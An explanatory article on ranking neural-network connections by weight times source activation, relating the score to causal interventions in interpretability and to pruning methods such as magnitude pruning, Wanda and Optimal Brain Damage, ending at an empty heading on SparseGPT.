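# Scoring neural network connections by weight times activation, and how far the scores track causal importance

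## Connections, circuits and what it means for a connection to matter

A neural network can have billions of connections, and anyone who wants to shrink or understand the network must decide which of them matter most. One way to rank them that takes little computation is to multiply each connection's weight by the activity of the unit it comes from. Engineers use rankings of this kind in pruning, where they delete connections to make a network smaller. Researchers also use them in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Both fields use the ranking as a proxy for how much the network's behaviour depends on each connection, which is harder to measure.

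### Units, weights and activations

An artificial neural network consists of simple numerical units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight and adds up the products, together with a constant, the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function then turns the pre-activation into the unit's output, its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. For a unit with two inputs:

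pre-activation: z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b

activation: a = max(0, z)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the earlier units, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is the bias. A connection between two units is called an edge, and it runs from a source unit to a target unit. Activity in the source raises the target's pre-activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Training sets the weights automatically, so they aren't guaranteed to make sense to a person, but sometimes they do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found units that detect curves at particular angles. The weights into such a unit from earlier, cruder curve detectors are arranged in the shape of a curve. They are positive along the curve for detectors of a similar angle and negative for detectors of the opposite angle. Another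 unit detects cars from windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

### The residual stream

Modern language models are transformers, whose layers connect in a less obvious way. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using ordinary units like those described above. After the final layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one number for each possible next token, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

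No layer overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it, so that at any depth

vector = token embedding + sum of all earlier attention outputs + sum of all earlier MLP outputs,

where the token embedding is the vector the model starts from. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output through another. (The model also rescales the vector before each layer, but on a fixed input this amounts to little more than division by a constant.)

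Each layer therefore connects directly to every later layer, however many others lie between them. Multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives the effective weights of this connection, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. An edge in a transformer thus need not correspond to any single number stored in the model.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons (the usual word for an MLP layer's units), so the neurons' outputs have to share them. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again.

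### Features and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing, which makes them less natural as endpoints for edges. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that these share. Polysemantic neurons make connections especially hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 different relations between concepts.

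The usual remedy is to work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) meant to represent one concept. Its activation is the length of the layer's activation vector along that direction. Researchers find features by training a dictionary, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a very long list. A single direction is only the simplest shape a concept can take. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on interpretable features with more complicated geometry, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it.

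The standard explanation for why a network doesn't give every concept its own neuron is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so all three readings are correct. If two features are on with strength 1, each reads 0.5 and the third reads zero, so we can still tell which two are on, but at half their true strength. If all three are on with strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

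Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks, where features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same tradeoff in general terms, explaining that the nonlinearity suppresses small and rare overlaps but also shrinks the true values. In InceptionV1, a working network, one layer has a clean car neuron, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

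Superposition is a less certain explanation for large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes only cautious claims about how far its results apply to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. Whatever causes polysemantic neurons, they still make poor endpoints for edges.

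### Circuits

A circuit is a subgraph of the network (some of its nodes and the edges between them) that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of a particular behaviour. The nodes may be neurons, features, or whole attention heads and MLP layers. Some circuits are meant to explain a capability across a dataset of prompts, while others trace how the model produced its next token on a single prompt.

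Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a small and unusually complete example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. An edge in such a model is a nonzero entry in a weight matrix. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

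The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two central neurons and two central attention channels to the rest of the network. So even in a model built to be legible, most of the connections at a given spot are irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. Gao and colleagues found the circuit by intervention, searching for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while holding every other node at a constant value.

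### Four choices behind any causal claim

An edge matters causally if the network's behaviour would have been different had the edge carried a different signal. The edge's causal effect is the change in some measure of behaviour when a researcher replaces that signal and runs the rest of the network forward. This effect has a definite value only once the researcher has fixed the measure, the inputs, the replacement signal and the state of the rest of the network.

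The measure is called the metric. It is a single number, such as the difference between two logits, and the choice of metric affects which components appear to matter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They could compare the logit of the correct letter with the average over the whole vocabulary or with the average over A, B, C and D. The second comparison cannot detect a component that only establishes that the answer must be one of those four letters. They chose this comparison because they wanted to know how the model selects the right letter, not how it recognises a multiple-choice question.

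The choice of inputs can make a component look irrelevant even though the model depends on it. In another task from Gao and colleagues, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. Replacing signals in one prompt with signals from its partner has no effect on the parts of the model that carry the variable's name, because their values are the same in both prompts. Replacing each signal with its average over the training data does change those parts, and reveals that the model depends on them to look up the variable.

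An ablation replaces a signal, commonly with zero, its average, or its value on another input. In one case from the same models, the choice of replacement changed the measured effect almost sixfold. Two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal, a measure of how deeply brackets are nested, to one channel of the residual stream. When Gao and colleagues set the second layer's contribution to zero, the model's loss on its training data rose by 0.004 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction error). When they replaced it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's contribution, the loss rose by only 0.0007. Both figures are correct, but the first measures what the model loses when the signal vanishes, and the second measures what the layer adds beyond a signal already available elsewhere.

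The effect of removing an edge also depends on the background, which is the state of all the other components during the intervention. If two sources send the same signal to a target that needs only one copy, removing either source alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the behaviour fail. An edge can therefore have no effect in the intact network and a large effect in a damaged one, even when its weight and signal are the same in both.

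### Direct and total effects

Even with all four fixed, "the effect of A on B" remains ambiguous when A can affect B by more than one route. Lieberum and colleagues explain this with a three-node diagram in which arrows run from A to B, from A to C, and from C to B. The total effect is the change in B when we change A and let everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change in B when we change only the value passed along the arrow from A to B, while C still receives the old value of A.

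A's direct effect on B can differ from its total effect. Suppose C = 2A and B = 3A − C. Raising A by one directly raises B by 3, but it also raises C by 2, which lowers B by 2, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect would still be 3 if C were 3A or 4A, but the total effect would be zero in the first case and negative in the second.

In Chinchilla, a large language model, Lieberum and colleagues used ordinary forward passes to compute the direct contribution of each of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers to the correct letter's logit. Of these, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When the researchers intervened on each of the 45 to measure its total effect, the results agreed only loosely with the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They guessed that later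 layers reduce logits that are too strong, but did not test this, and they said the measurement itself might be partly responsible. One attention head in layer 24 showed the opposite pattern. Its total effect was large because it supplies information to later heads, which write to the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when we remove the component. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits for both. The model still performed the task when they held every node outside the circuit at its average value, and its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit's nodes. They acknowledge that stricter tests exist, such as requiring that an irrelevant node can take any value it shows in training without harming the task. This requirement was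 much harder to satisfy in their early experiments than the test with averages.

A single edge can easily be necessary or sufficient without being both, as the three-node diagram shows. Suppose A is active and each route to B, the direct edge and the path through C, adds 1 to B's pre-activation. If B fires only when its pre-activation reaches 2, it needs both routes, so the direct edge is necessary but not sufficient. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes the direct edge sufficient but no longer necessary, since the path through C can then make B fire on its own.

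In both versions the edge has the same weight, its source has the same activation, and it adds exactly 1 to its target. A score computed from those quantities in a single forward pass will be identical in the two networks, although cutting the edge silences B in one and changes nothing in the other. The score measures what flowed along the edge, and testing what depended on it requires an intervention. How much we can conclude from the score, which takes less computation, depends on how often it agrees with interventions in real networks and what causes any disagreement.

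## How the weight-times-activation score is computed

One forward pass supplies every activation in a network, and one multiplication per edge then gives every weight-times-activation score. For an edge from source i to target j, on one input,

score: s_ij = |w_ij| × |a_i|

where w_ij is the weight, a_i is the source's activation, and the bars remove any minus sign. The same product with its sign kept is the edge's contribution:

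contribution: c_ij = w_ij × a_i

The score is the size of the contribution, whether it raises or lowers the target's pre-activation.

### What the score gets exactly right

In terms of contributions, the target's pre-activation is

z_j = c_1j + c_2j + … + c_nj + b_j

If we set the edge from source k to zero and leave everything else alone, the pre-activation changes from z_j to z_j − c_kj. The size of this change is |c_kj|, which is the edge's score. This result is exact for any weights and activations, and for any nonlinearity in the target, because the nonlinearity acts only after the sum.

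Setting an edge to zero can mean deleting its weight, as in pruning, or zeroing its signal on one input, as in circuit analysis. Either operation makes the product zero, so the same score applies to both. Cutting several edges into one target together changes the target's pre-activation by the sum of their signed contributions.

The score is guaranteed to match the effect of cutting an edge only on the target's pre-activation. If a ReLU target's pre-activation is already negative, cutting an edge with a positive contribution makes it more negative, and nothing later in the network changes. The guarantee also assumes that cutting an edge sets its signal to zero. Activation patching instead replaces the signal with its value from another run, so it can rank the same edges differently.

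### A target with three sources

Consider a target T with no bias and three sources, A, B and C. Its pre-activation is 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5.

| Source | Weight | Activation | Contribution | Score | T's pre-activation with this edge at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The score ranks the edges B, A, C. Cutting them one at a time confirms this order. T's pre-activation falls by 3 without B, falls by 2 without A, and rises by 1.5 without C. The pre-activation stays positive in all three tests, so if T is a ReLU unit, its activation changes by the same amounts.

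Ranking by the size of the weight gives A, C, B, which puts the edge with the largest effect on T last. Ranking by activation puts B first but leaves A and C tied. The ranking by score can change with the input. If B's activation were 1 instead of 6, its contribution would fall to 0.5 and the order would be A, C, B, the same as the ranking by weight.

### Why neither factor is enough alone

The argument for combining weight and activation is older than the study of circuits in modern networks. Sanger proposed a "contribution analysis" in 1989 and applied it to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (1994), repeat his reasoning that a connection contributes little if either its weight or its source's activation is small, even if the other is large.

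Shultz and Elman had another reason to score connections. Their networks grew during training, adding one hidden unit at a time, and the inputs and early hidden units also connected directly to the output. Hidden-unit activations alone don't capture the signals sent along these direct connections. Looking only at the weights didn't help either, because they formed complicated patterns that differed between networks trained on the same problem. Contributions measure every connection into the output in the same way, whether it starts at an input or a hidden unit.

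There is also a mathematical reason to distrust either factor by itself. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all of a source's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number k. Its pre-activation grows by the factor k, and so does its activation, because max(0, kz) = k × max(0, z). If we then divide all its outgoing weights by k, every target receives exactly what it received before:

(w_ij / k) × (k × a_i) = w_ij × a_i

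The network still computes the same function, and the score of every edge leaving that source stays the same, but the activation and the weights change. In the example, reducing B's activation to 1 and raising its weight to 3 changes the ranking by weight from A, C, B to B, A, C. Raising A's activation to 10 and reducing its weight to 0.2 moves A to the top of the ranking by activation. With a suitable k, we can move any active source with a nonzero weight to the top or bottom of either ranking.

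Unlike rescaling the source, rescaling the target changes the scores. If we multiply T's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function stays the same, but all three scores become ten times larger. The raw score is therefore a fair way to compare edges that enter the same target. Comparing edges that enter different targets is less safe, because part of the difference may reflect only the targets' scales.

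### Keeping the sign

Taking absolute values ranks strong inhibitors and strong exciters together at the top of the list. This suits pruning, where deleting either kind disturbs the target. However, the scores can no longer be summed to find the effect of cutting several edges. The scores of B and C total 4.5, but cutting both lowers T's pre-activation by only 1.5 because their contributions partly cancel. Summing the signed contributions gives the correct change, and their signs show which edges oppose each other.

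Sanger used a different sign convention, multiplying each contribution to an output unit by +1 if the correct output for that example was high and by −1 if it was low. A positive value then means that the edge pushes the output towards the correct answer, not necessarily that it raises the unit's input. This method requires a label for each example.

Shultz and Elman kept this convention but came to doubt it, because it seemed to obscure how their networks decided which of two interlocking spirals a point lay on. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane dropped the convention, leaving the plain product of weight and activation. They argued that a description of the forward pass should not depend on the correct answer, which plays no part in it.

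### Combining scores over many inputs

To rank edges for a whole dataset, we combine each edge's scores from many inputs into one number. The weight is the same on every input, so an edge's average score is the size of its weight multiplied by the average size of the source's activation. Using a different kind of average can reverse the ranking of edges.

Suppose two edges into the same target both have a weight of 1. The first edge's source has an activation of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while the second edge's source has an activation of 0.5 on every input. With the ordinary average, the first edge scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.5. With the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared activation, the first edge scores 1 and the second still scores 0.5, so the ranking reverses. Both averages are valid. The ordinary average reflects the typical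 disturbance from cutting an edge, while the root mean square gives extra weight to occasional large disturbances. Wanda, a method for pruning language models, measures activations with the L2 norm, which also squares them before combining them.

If activations can be negative, the score also depends on whether we take the absolute value before or after averaging. For a source whose activation is +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the rest, the score is three times the weight's absolute value if we take it before averaging, and zero if we take it after. The two calculations agree for ReLU sources, whose activations are never negative.

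Another option is to measure how much the contribution varies. The steady source above always adds 0.5, so its variation is zero, and raising the target's bias by 0.5 would fully replace it. Shultz and colleagues took this approach. They applied principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, to the contributions to a network's output over a set of inputs. They had to decide whether to standardise the contributions first, which means rescaling each edge's values to have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of w × a is |w| times the standard deviation of a, so standardising removes the size of the weight and leaves only the pattern of activations.

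For one network trained on the two-spirals task, two components of the unstandardised contributions together separated the spirals, except for 11 of the 97 points on each. No earlier analysis with standardised contributions had done so. This is some evidence that the weight carries information that the activation lacks, but it comes from very small networks, and the researchers judged the components by whether they could make sense of them. They mentioned that the method might be used to predict the effects of deliberately damaging a network.

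### Edges between channels

In image networks, an edge often joins two channels. A channel is one detector repeated at every position in the image, so its activation is a grid of numbers, and so is its contribution to a later channel. Adding the grids from all the sources, plus the bias, still gives the target's exact pre-activation at every position. But ranking the edges requires reducing each grid to a single number.

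*Summit* (2019), which presents a tool for visualising what InceptionV1 has learned about each class of image, uses the largest value in the grid. The reasoning is that this value reflects how strongly a pattern such as a dog's ear appears, whereas the sum might reflect how many places the pattern appears in. As a side effect, a source that strongly inhibits the target everywhere ranks low because it has no large positive value.

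*Summit* also avoids averaging. For each image of a class, the tool marks the edges from the five strongest sources into every channel, and an edge's final strength is the number of images for which it was marked. One unusual image can't dominate this count, but an edge that barely makes the top five adds as much to it as one that far exceeds the rest. An algorithm designed to rank web pages then selects the most important channels, using both the counts and how often each channel is among the most active. The diagrams show, for example, detectors for fur, ears and eyes feeding detectors for the face and body of a white wolf. *Summit* calls them attribution graphs, a name researchers now mostly use for graphs of a language model's computation on a single prompt.

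### Dividing by the target's total input

Dividing each contribution by the target's pre-activation turns it into a share, c_ij / z_j. In the example, the shares of T's pre-activation are 57% for A, 86% for B and −43% for C. Dividing doesn't change how the contributions to one target rank by magnitude. Shares also don't depend on the target's scale, because multiplying all of T's incoming weights and its bias by 10 multiplies both c_ij and z_j by 10. This makes edges into different targets easier to compare, though a large share of an unimportant target may still matter very little.

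*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* uses shares to trace an image classifier's output back to individual pixels. The method starts with the output value, called "relevance", and divides it among the output unit's sources in proportion to their shares. It repeats the division at each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If the units have no biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A bias has its own share, b_j / z_j, which belongs to no source.

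Shares become unreliable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If C's activation were 3, it would contribute −4.5 and T's pre-activation would be only 0.5. The shares would then be 400% for A, 600% for B and −900% for C. They would still add up to 100%, but small changes in the input that barely altered the contributions would change the shares greatly.

The same paper gives two remedies. The first adds a small constant to the size of the denominator to move it away from zero. With a constant of 0.5, the shares shrink to 200%, 300% and −450%, which add up to only 50%, so half of the relevance is lost at this unit. The second remedy treats positive and negative contributions separately. A and B then supply 40% and 60% of the positive input, and C supplies all of the negative. No share can exceed 100%, but the analyst must decide how much relevance to give each side.

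### Following a path through several edges

Most sources affect the output through a chain of units, so we may want to score a whole path. Suppose T is a ReLU unit that feeds a later unit U with weight 2. T's activation is 3.5, and it contributes 7 to U. The contribution of B to U by way of T is B's activation times both weights:

6 × 0.5 × 2 = 6

We can check this by cutting the edge from B to T. T's activation falls from 3.5 to 0.5, so its contribution to U falls from 7 to 1, a drop of 6. The paths from A and C contribute 4 and −3, and the three paths add up to T's full contribution of 7.

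B's contribution to U through T is B's share of T multiplied by T's contribution to U, or 3/3.5 × 7 = 6. Multiplying the scores of the two edges wrongly gives 3 × 7 = 21, because T's activation enters the calculation a second time. For an active ReLU unit without a bias, passing shares backwards and multiplying weights forwards are the same calculation.

The path result, unlike the single-edge result, holds only if T stays above zero after the cut. If we cut A and B together, T's pre-activation drops to −1.5 and its activation to zero, so U loses 7 instead of the 10 predicted from the two paths.

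A score can also leave out activations and use only weights, by multiplying the weights along each path between two units and adding up the products. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call the results expanded weights and show how they can mislead. InceptionV1 has detectors that fire where fine texture on one side of a spot meets a smooth area on the other. A boundary detector in the next layer combines detectors of both orientations, texture on the left and texture on the right. An earlier neuron that responds to fine texture excites some of these detectors and inhibits others, so its paths to the boundary detector cancel. Its expanded weight is therefore close to zero, even though it excites the boundary detector in some images and inhibits it in others. A path score for a single image can avoid this problem, because detectors that are inactive in that image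 contribute nothing.

### From weights to flow graphs

The vision researchers who popularized circuit diagrams mostly worked from weights alone. Olah and colleagues interpreted a positive weight between two neurons in InceptionV1 to mean that if the earlier neuron fires at that position, it excites the later one. This interpretation applies to every image, unlike a score computed on one image, but it doesn't specify how often or how strongly the earlier neuron fires.

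Voss and colleagues generally drew the connections with the largest weights. They acknowledged that each neuron also has a long tail of small weights, and that they didn't know how much of the explanation lies there. This choice could mislead because, as in the example of B, a small weight from a very active neuron can contribute more than a large weight from a quiet one. For curve detectors, though, the large weights seem to capture most of the mechanism. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their understanding of the original, and report that it closely imitated the original detectors. This is better evidence than any ranking because it tests the explanation by rebuilding the behaviour.

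Weights are harder to interpret on their own in language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that the role of a polysemantic neuron in these models depends on the context. One response was to diagram what a model does on a single prompt.

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) turns one forward pass of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into a flow graph and labels each node with the token it most strongly promotes. A complete graph would have many thousands of nodes, so the tool scores the edges at each step and shows only the highest-scoring ones. Where the model multiplies a neuron's output vector by the neuron's activation, the score is the activation alone. Where the model adds vectors, the score is the length of the vector being added.

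Scoring neurons by activation leaves out the weights, just as reading the largest weights leaves out the activations. A neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the residual stream, so the length of what it adds is the activation's size times the length of that vector. Scoring by activation could therefore rank a moderately active neuron with a long output vector too low.

Another of Katz and Belinkov's findings suggests that including that factor would not settle the matter either. In the medium-sized GPT-2, each of the last six layers has at least one neuron that ranks among its 100 most active, out of 4,096, on more than 85% of the prompts they studied. These neurons also have exceptionally long output vectors, so they would score highly on activation, vector length or the product of the two. But when Katz and Belinkov converted the vectors into predictions over the vocabulary,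 the predictions were unusually spread out. They suggest that the neurons act as a kind of constant bias and don't change the final probabilities much. They had not tested this by intervention, and they cite earlier work in which a model performed significantly worse when the outlying dimensions associated with such neurons were ignored as it ran.

The flow graphs partly matched a known circuit. Other researchers had used interventions to find the attention heads that the smallest GPT-2 uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The graph for that prompt showed some of the same heads promoting "Mary" and one suppressing it. Katz and Belinkov suggest using the graphs to speed up such research, not to replace it. They note that their methods are not causal and that leaving the less active neurons out of a graph could lead to misleading conclusions.

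Later work on language models used both factors again. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) score a connection between two features by multiplying the earlier feature's activation on the current input by a fixed number computed from trained weights. They start from one feature, keep only its most important sources, and repeat this for each source to build a circuit path by path. *Circuit Tracing* extended this approach to attribution graphs of an 18-layer language model.

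## What the score achieves in network pruning

Pruning is the largest test of the weight-times-activation score so far. An engineer ranks a network's weights by score, sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero, and measures how much performance drops. The fraction of weights set to zero is called sparsity. If low scores mark unimportant connections, performance should drop little even at high sparsity.

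### Magnitude pruning

The traditional method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values and ignores activations. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes it as the simplest and most widely used criterion. On small vision networks, it can usually remove half the weights with little loss of accuracy. It can also work during training, because the remaining weights have time to adapt. Gao and colleagues made their sparse transformers this way, keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step.

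Retraining a large language model is expensive, and without it magnitude pruning often fails. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) tested it on OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 8 tokens. Deleting the smaller half of the weights raised OPT-175B's perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000. The model could lose only about 10% of its weights before its accuracy dropped significantly, while BLOOM-176B could lose about 30%.

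### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, added activations to the ranking. Their method, Wanda, runs the model on 128 passages of web text, the calibration data, and gives each weight the score

S_ij = |w_ij| × ‖a_i‖

where ‖a_i‖ is the L2 norm of source i, the square root of its squared activations summed over all calibration tokens. For each target, Wanda then deletes the same fraction of incoming weights, starting with the lowest scores. It prunes one layer at a time and recomputes the activations after each, so the scores in later layers take account of the earlier deletions. The surviving weights keep their values.

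The score has a simple justification. Deleting one weight removes only that edge's contribution, w_ij × a_i(t) on token t, so the squared error summed over all tokens is

Σ_t (w_ij × a_i(t))² = w_ij² × ‖a_i‖² = S_ij²

A weight's Wanda score is exactly the square root of the squared error from deleting that weight alone. Magnitude pruning ranks weights as this score would if every source had the same norm.

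That assumption is badly wrong in large language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in models above about 6 billion parameters, a few dimensions of the hidden state carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. Setting these dimensions to zero severely damages the model's predictions. Suppose a weight of 0.02 multiplies a dimension with norm 100, and a weight of 0.5 multiplies one with norm 1. Their scores are 2 and 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, even though this causes 16 times as much squared error as deleting the second.

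However, these outliers can't fully explain Wanda's advantage. Wanda also beat magnitude pruning on two image classifiers and on OPT-125M, which is far smaller than the models in which such extreme values appear.

### Wanda's results

Sun and colleagues compared Wanda with magnitude pruning and with SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh had introduced earlier that year. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text for two of the models.

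| Model | Sparsity | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 50% | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA-7B | 60% | 5.68 | about 600 | 10.66 | 10.51 |
| LLaMA-7B | 80% | 5.68 | about 100,000 | about 5,000 | about 200 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 50% | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 60% | 3.12 | 8.21 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80% | 3.12 | about 30,000 | about 100 | 25.86 |

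At 50% and 60% sparsity, Wanda nearly matched SparseGPT with much less computation. Scoring the weights of LLaMA-7B took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT, not counting the forward pass that both need. Wanda also needed very little calibration data. With a single passage, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B pruned by Wanda stayed within half a point of the result with 128 passages, while with SparseGPT it rose by about three points. At 80% sparsity, all three methods seriously damaged the model, SparseGPT the least.

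Unlike ordinary magnitude pruning, Wanda includes activations in its scores and compares weights within each target instead of across a whole layer. Sun and colleagues added these changes one at a time when pruning LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity. Including activations cut perplexity from 17.29 to 7.95, and comparing weights within each target cut it further, to 7.26.

The second improvement is surprising because ranking across the whole layer deletes the set of weights with the lowest total squared score. Deleting the same fraction of weights from every target can only raise that total, yet the pruned model was better. One possible reason is that raw scores depend on the target's scale. But on the image classifiers, ranking across the layer worked slightly better, so pruning each target equally isn't always the better method.

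When the researchers deleted half of the weights leaving each source, perplexity was 8.86 whichever score they used, because edges from the same source share the same activation norm and differ only in their weights. Magnitude pruning with this grouping thus recovered most of Wanda's advantage without using activations. The grouping probably helps because it keeps half of the edges from very active sources, whereas magnitude pruning would otherwise delete many of those edges.

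### Correlated inputs

Wanda's score is exact for one deletion, but pruning deletes billions of weights at once. For two edges into the same target, the squared error from deleting both is

w₁²‖a₁‖² + w₂²‖a₂‖² + 2w₁w₂(a₁·a₂)

where a₁·a₂ is the product of the two sources' activations, summed over all tokens. The first two terms are the squared scores. The third, the cross term, depends on how the sources vary together, and Wanda leaves it out.

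Suppose two sources have identical activations on every token, with a squared norm of 100, and their weights are +1 and −1. Each edge has a score of 10, and deleting either one alone causes a squared error of 100. But their contributions always cancel, so deleting both causes a squared error of 100 + 100 − 200 = 0. Wanda would rank both edges as important and might keep them instead of useful weights.

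The summed scores can also underestimate the error. If both weights are +1, the squared scores add up to 200, but deleting both edges causes a squared error of 400. In this case, we could delete one edge without causing any error by doubling the weight of the other. Wanda cannot do this because it never changes the weights it keeps.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three pruning methods by what each tries to minimise. Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared deleted weights. Wanda minimises the same sum with each term multiplied by the source's average squared activation. SparseGPT approximately minimises the squared error in the layer's output, which includes the cross terms.

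### Curvature of the loss

The cross terms were already a subject of dispute in pruning research around 1990. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to delete the weights that would least increase the network's loss, its error on the training data. At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, so its slope with respect to each weight is close to zero. The cost of a small change then depends on the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weight moves. Deleting a weight w whose curvature is h raises the loss by approximately

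½ × h × w²

On a single input, h is the source's squared activation multiplied by c_j, the curvature of the loss with respect to the target's pre-activation. (This holds when each weight belongs to only one connection.) The estimated cost of deleting an edge is therefore

½ × c_j × (w_ij × a_i)²

This is the square of the weight-times-activation score, multiplied by a factor for how much the loss depends on the target. For edges into the same target, on a single input where c_j is positive, the two methods give the same ranking. They can disagree about edges into different targets, and also when we average over inputs, because c_j varies between inputs. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that replaces the whole network's loss with the squared error of each neuron's output.

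Optimal Brain Damage has the same weakness with correlated inputs as Wanda because it uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. The diagonal entries describe the effect of changing one weight alone, and the off-diagonal entries describe how that effect depends on changes to another weight. Le Cun and colleagues left out the off-diagonal entries because even their network of about 2,600 parameters had a Hessian with 6.5 million entries.

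"Optimal Brain Damage" tested the approximation on a network that read handwritten digits. The sum of the estimated increases in loss from deleting each parameter predicted the actual loss well until about 800 parameters, or 30% of the total, had been deleted. Beyond that point, the loss was higher than predicted. The paper attributes this partly to the growing importance of the off-diagonal terms and partly to the deletion of larger weights, whose effect on the loss is poorly predicted by the curvature at the starting point.

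Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the off-diagonal terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, estimates the cost of deleting weight q as

w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. This is the cost after the other weights have changed to compensate as well as they can, and the method also calculates those changes. A weight can therefore be cheap to delete even if deleting it alone would do great damage, provided that other weights can take over its work.

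Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the difference on a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the trained network they show, each of the three methods chose a different weight to delete. After Optimal Brain Surgeon's deletion, the network could still compute XOR without retraining. After either of the other deletions, even further training couldn't reduce the error to zero. The example is tiny, but they also report large off-diagonal terms in every problem they had studied.

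### SparseGPT

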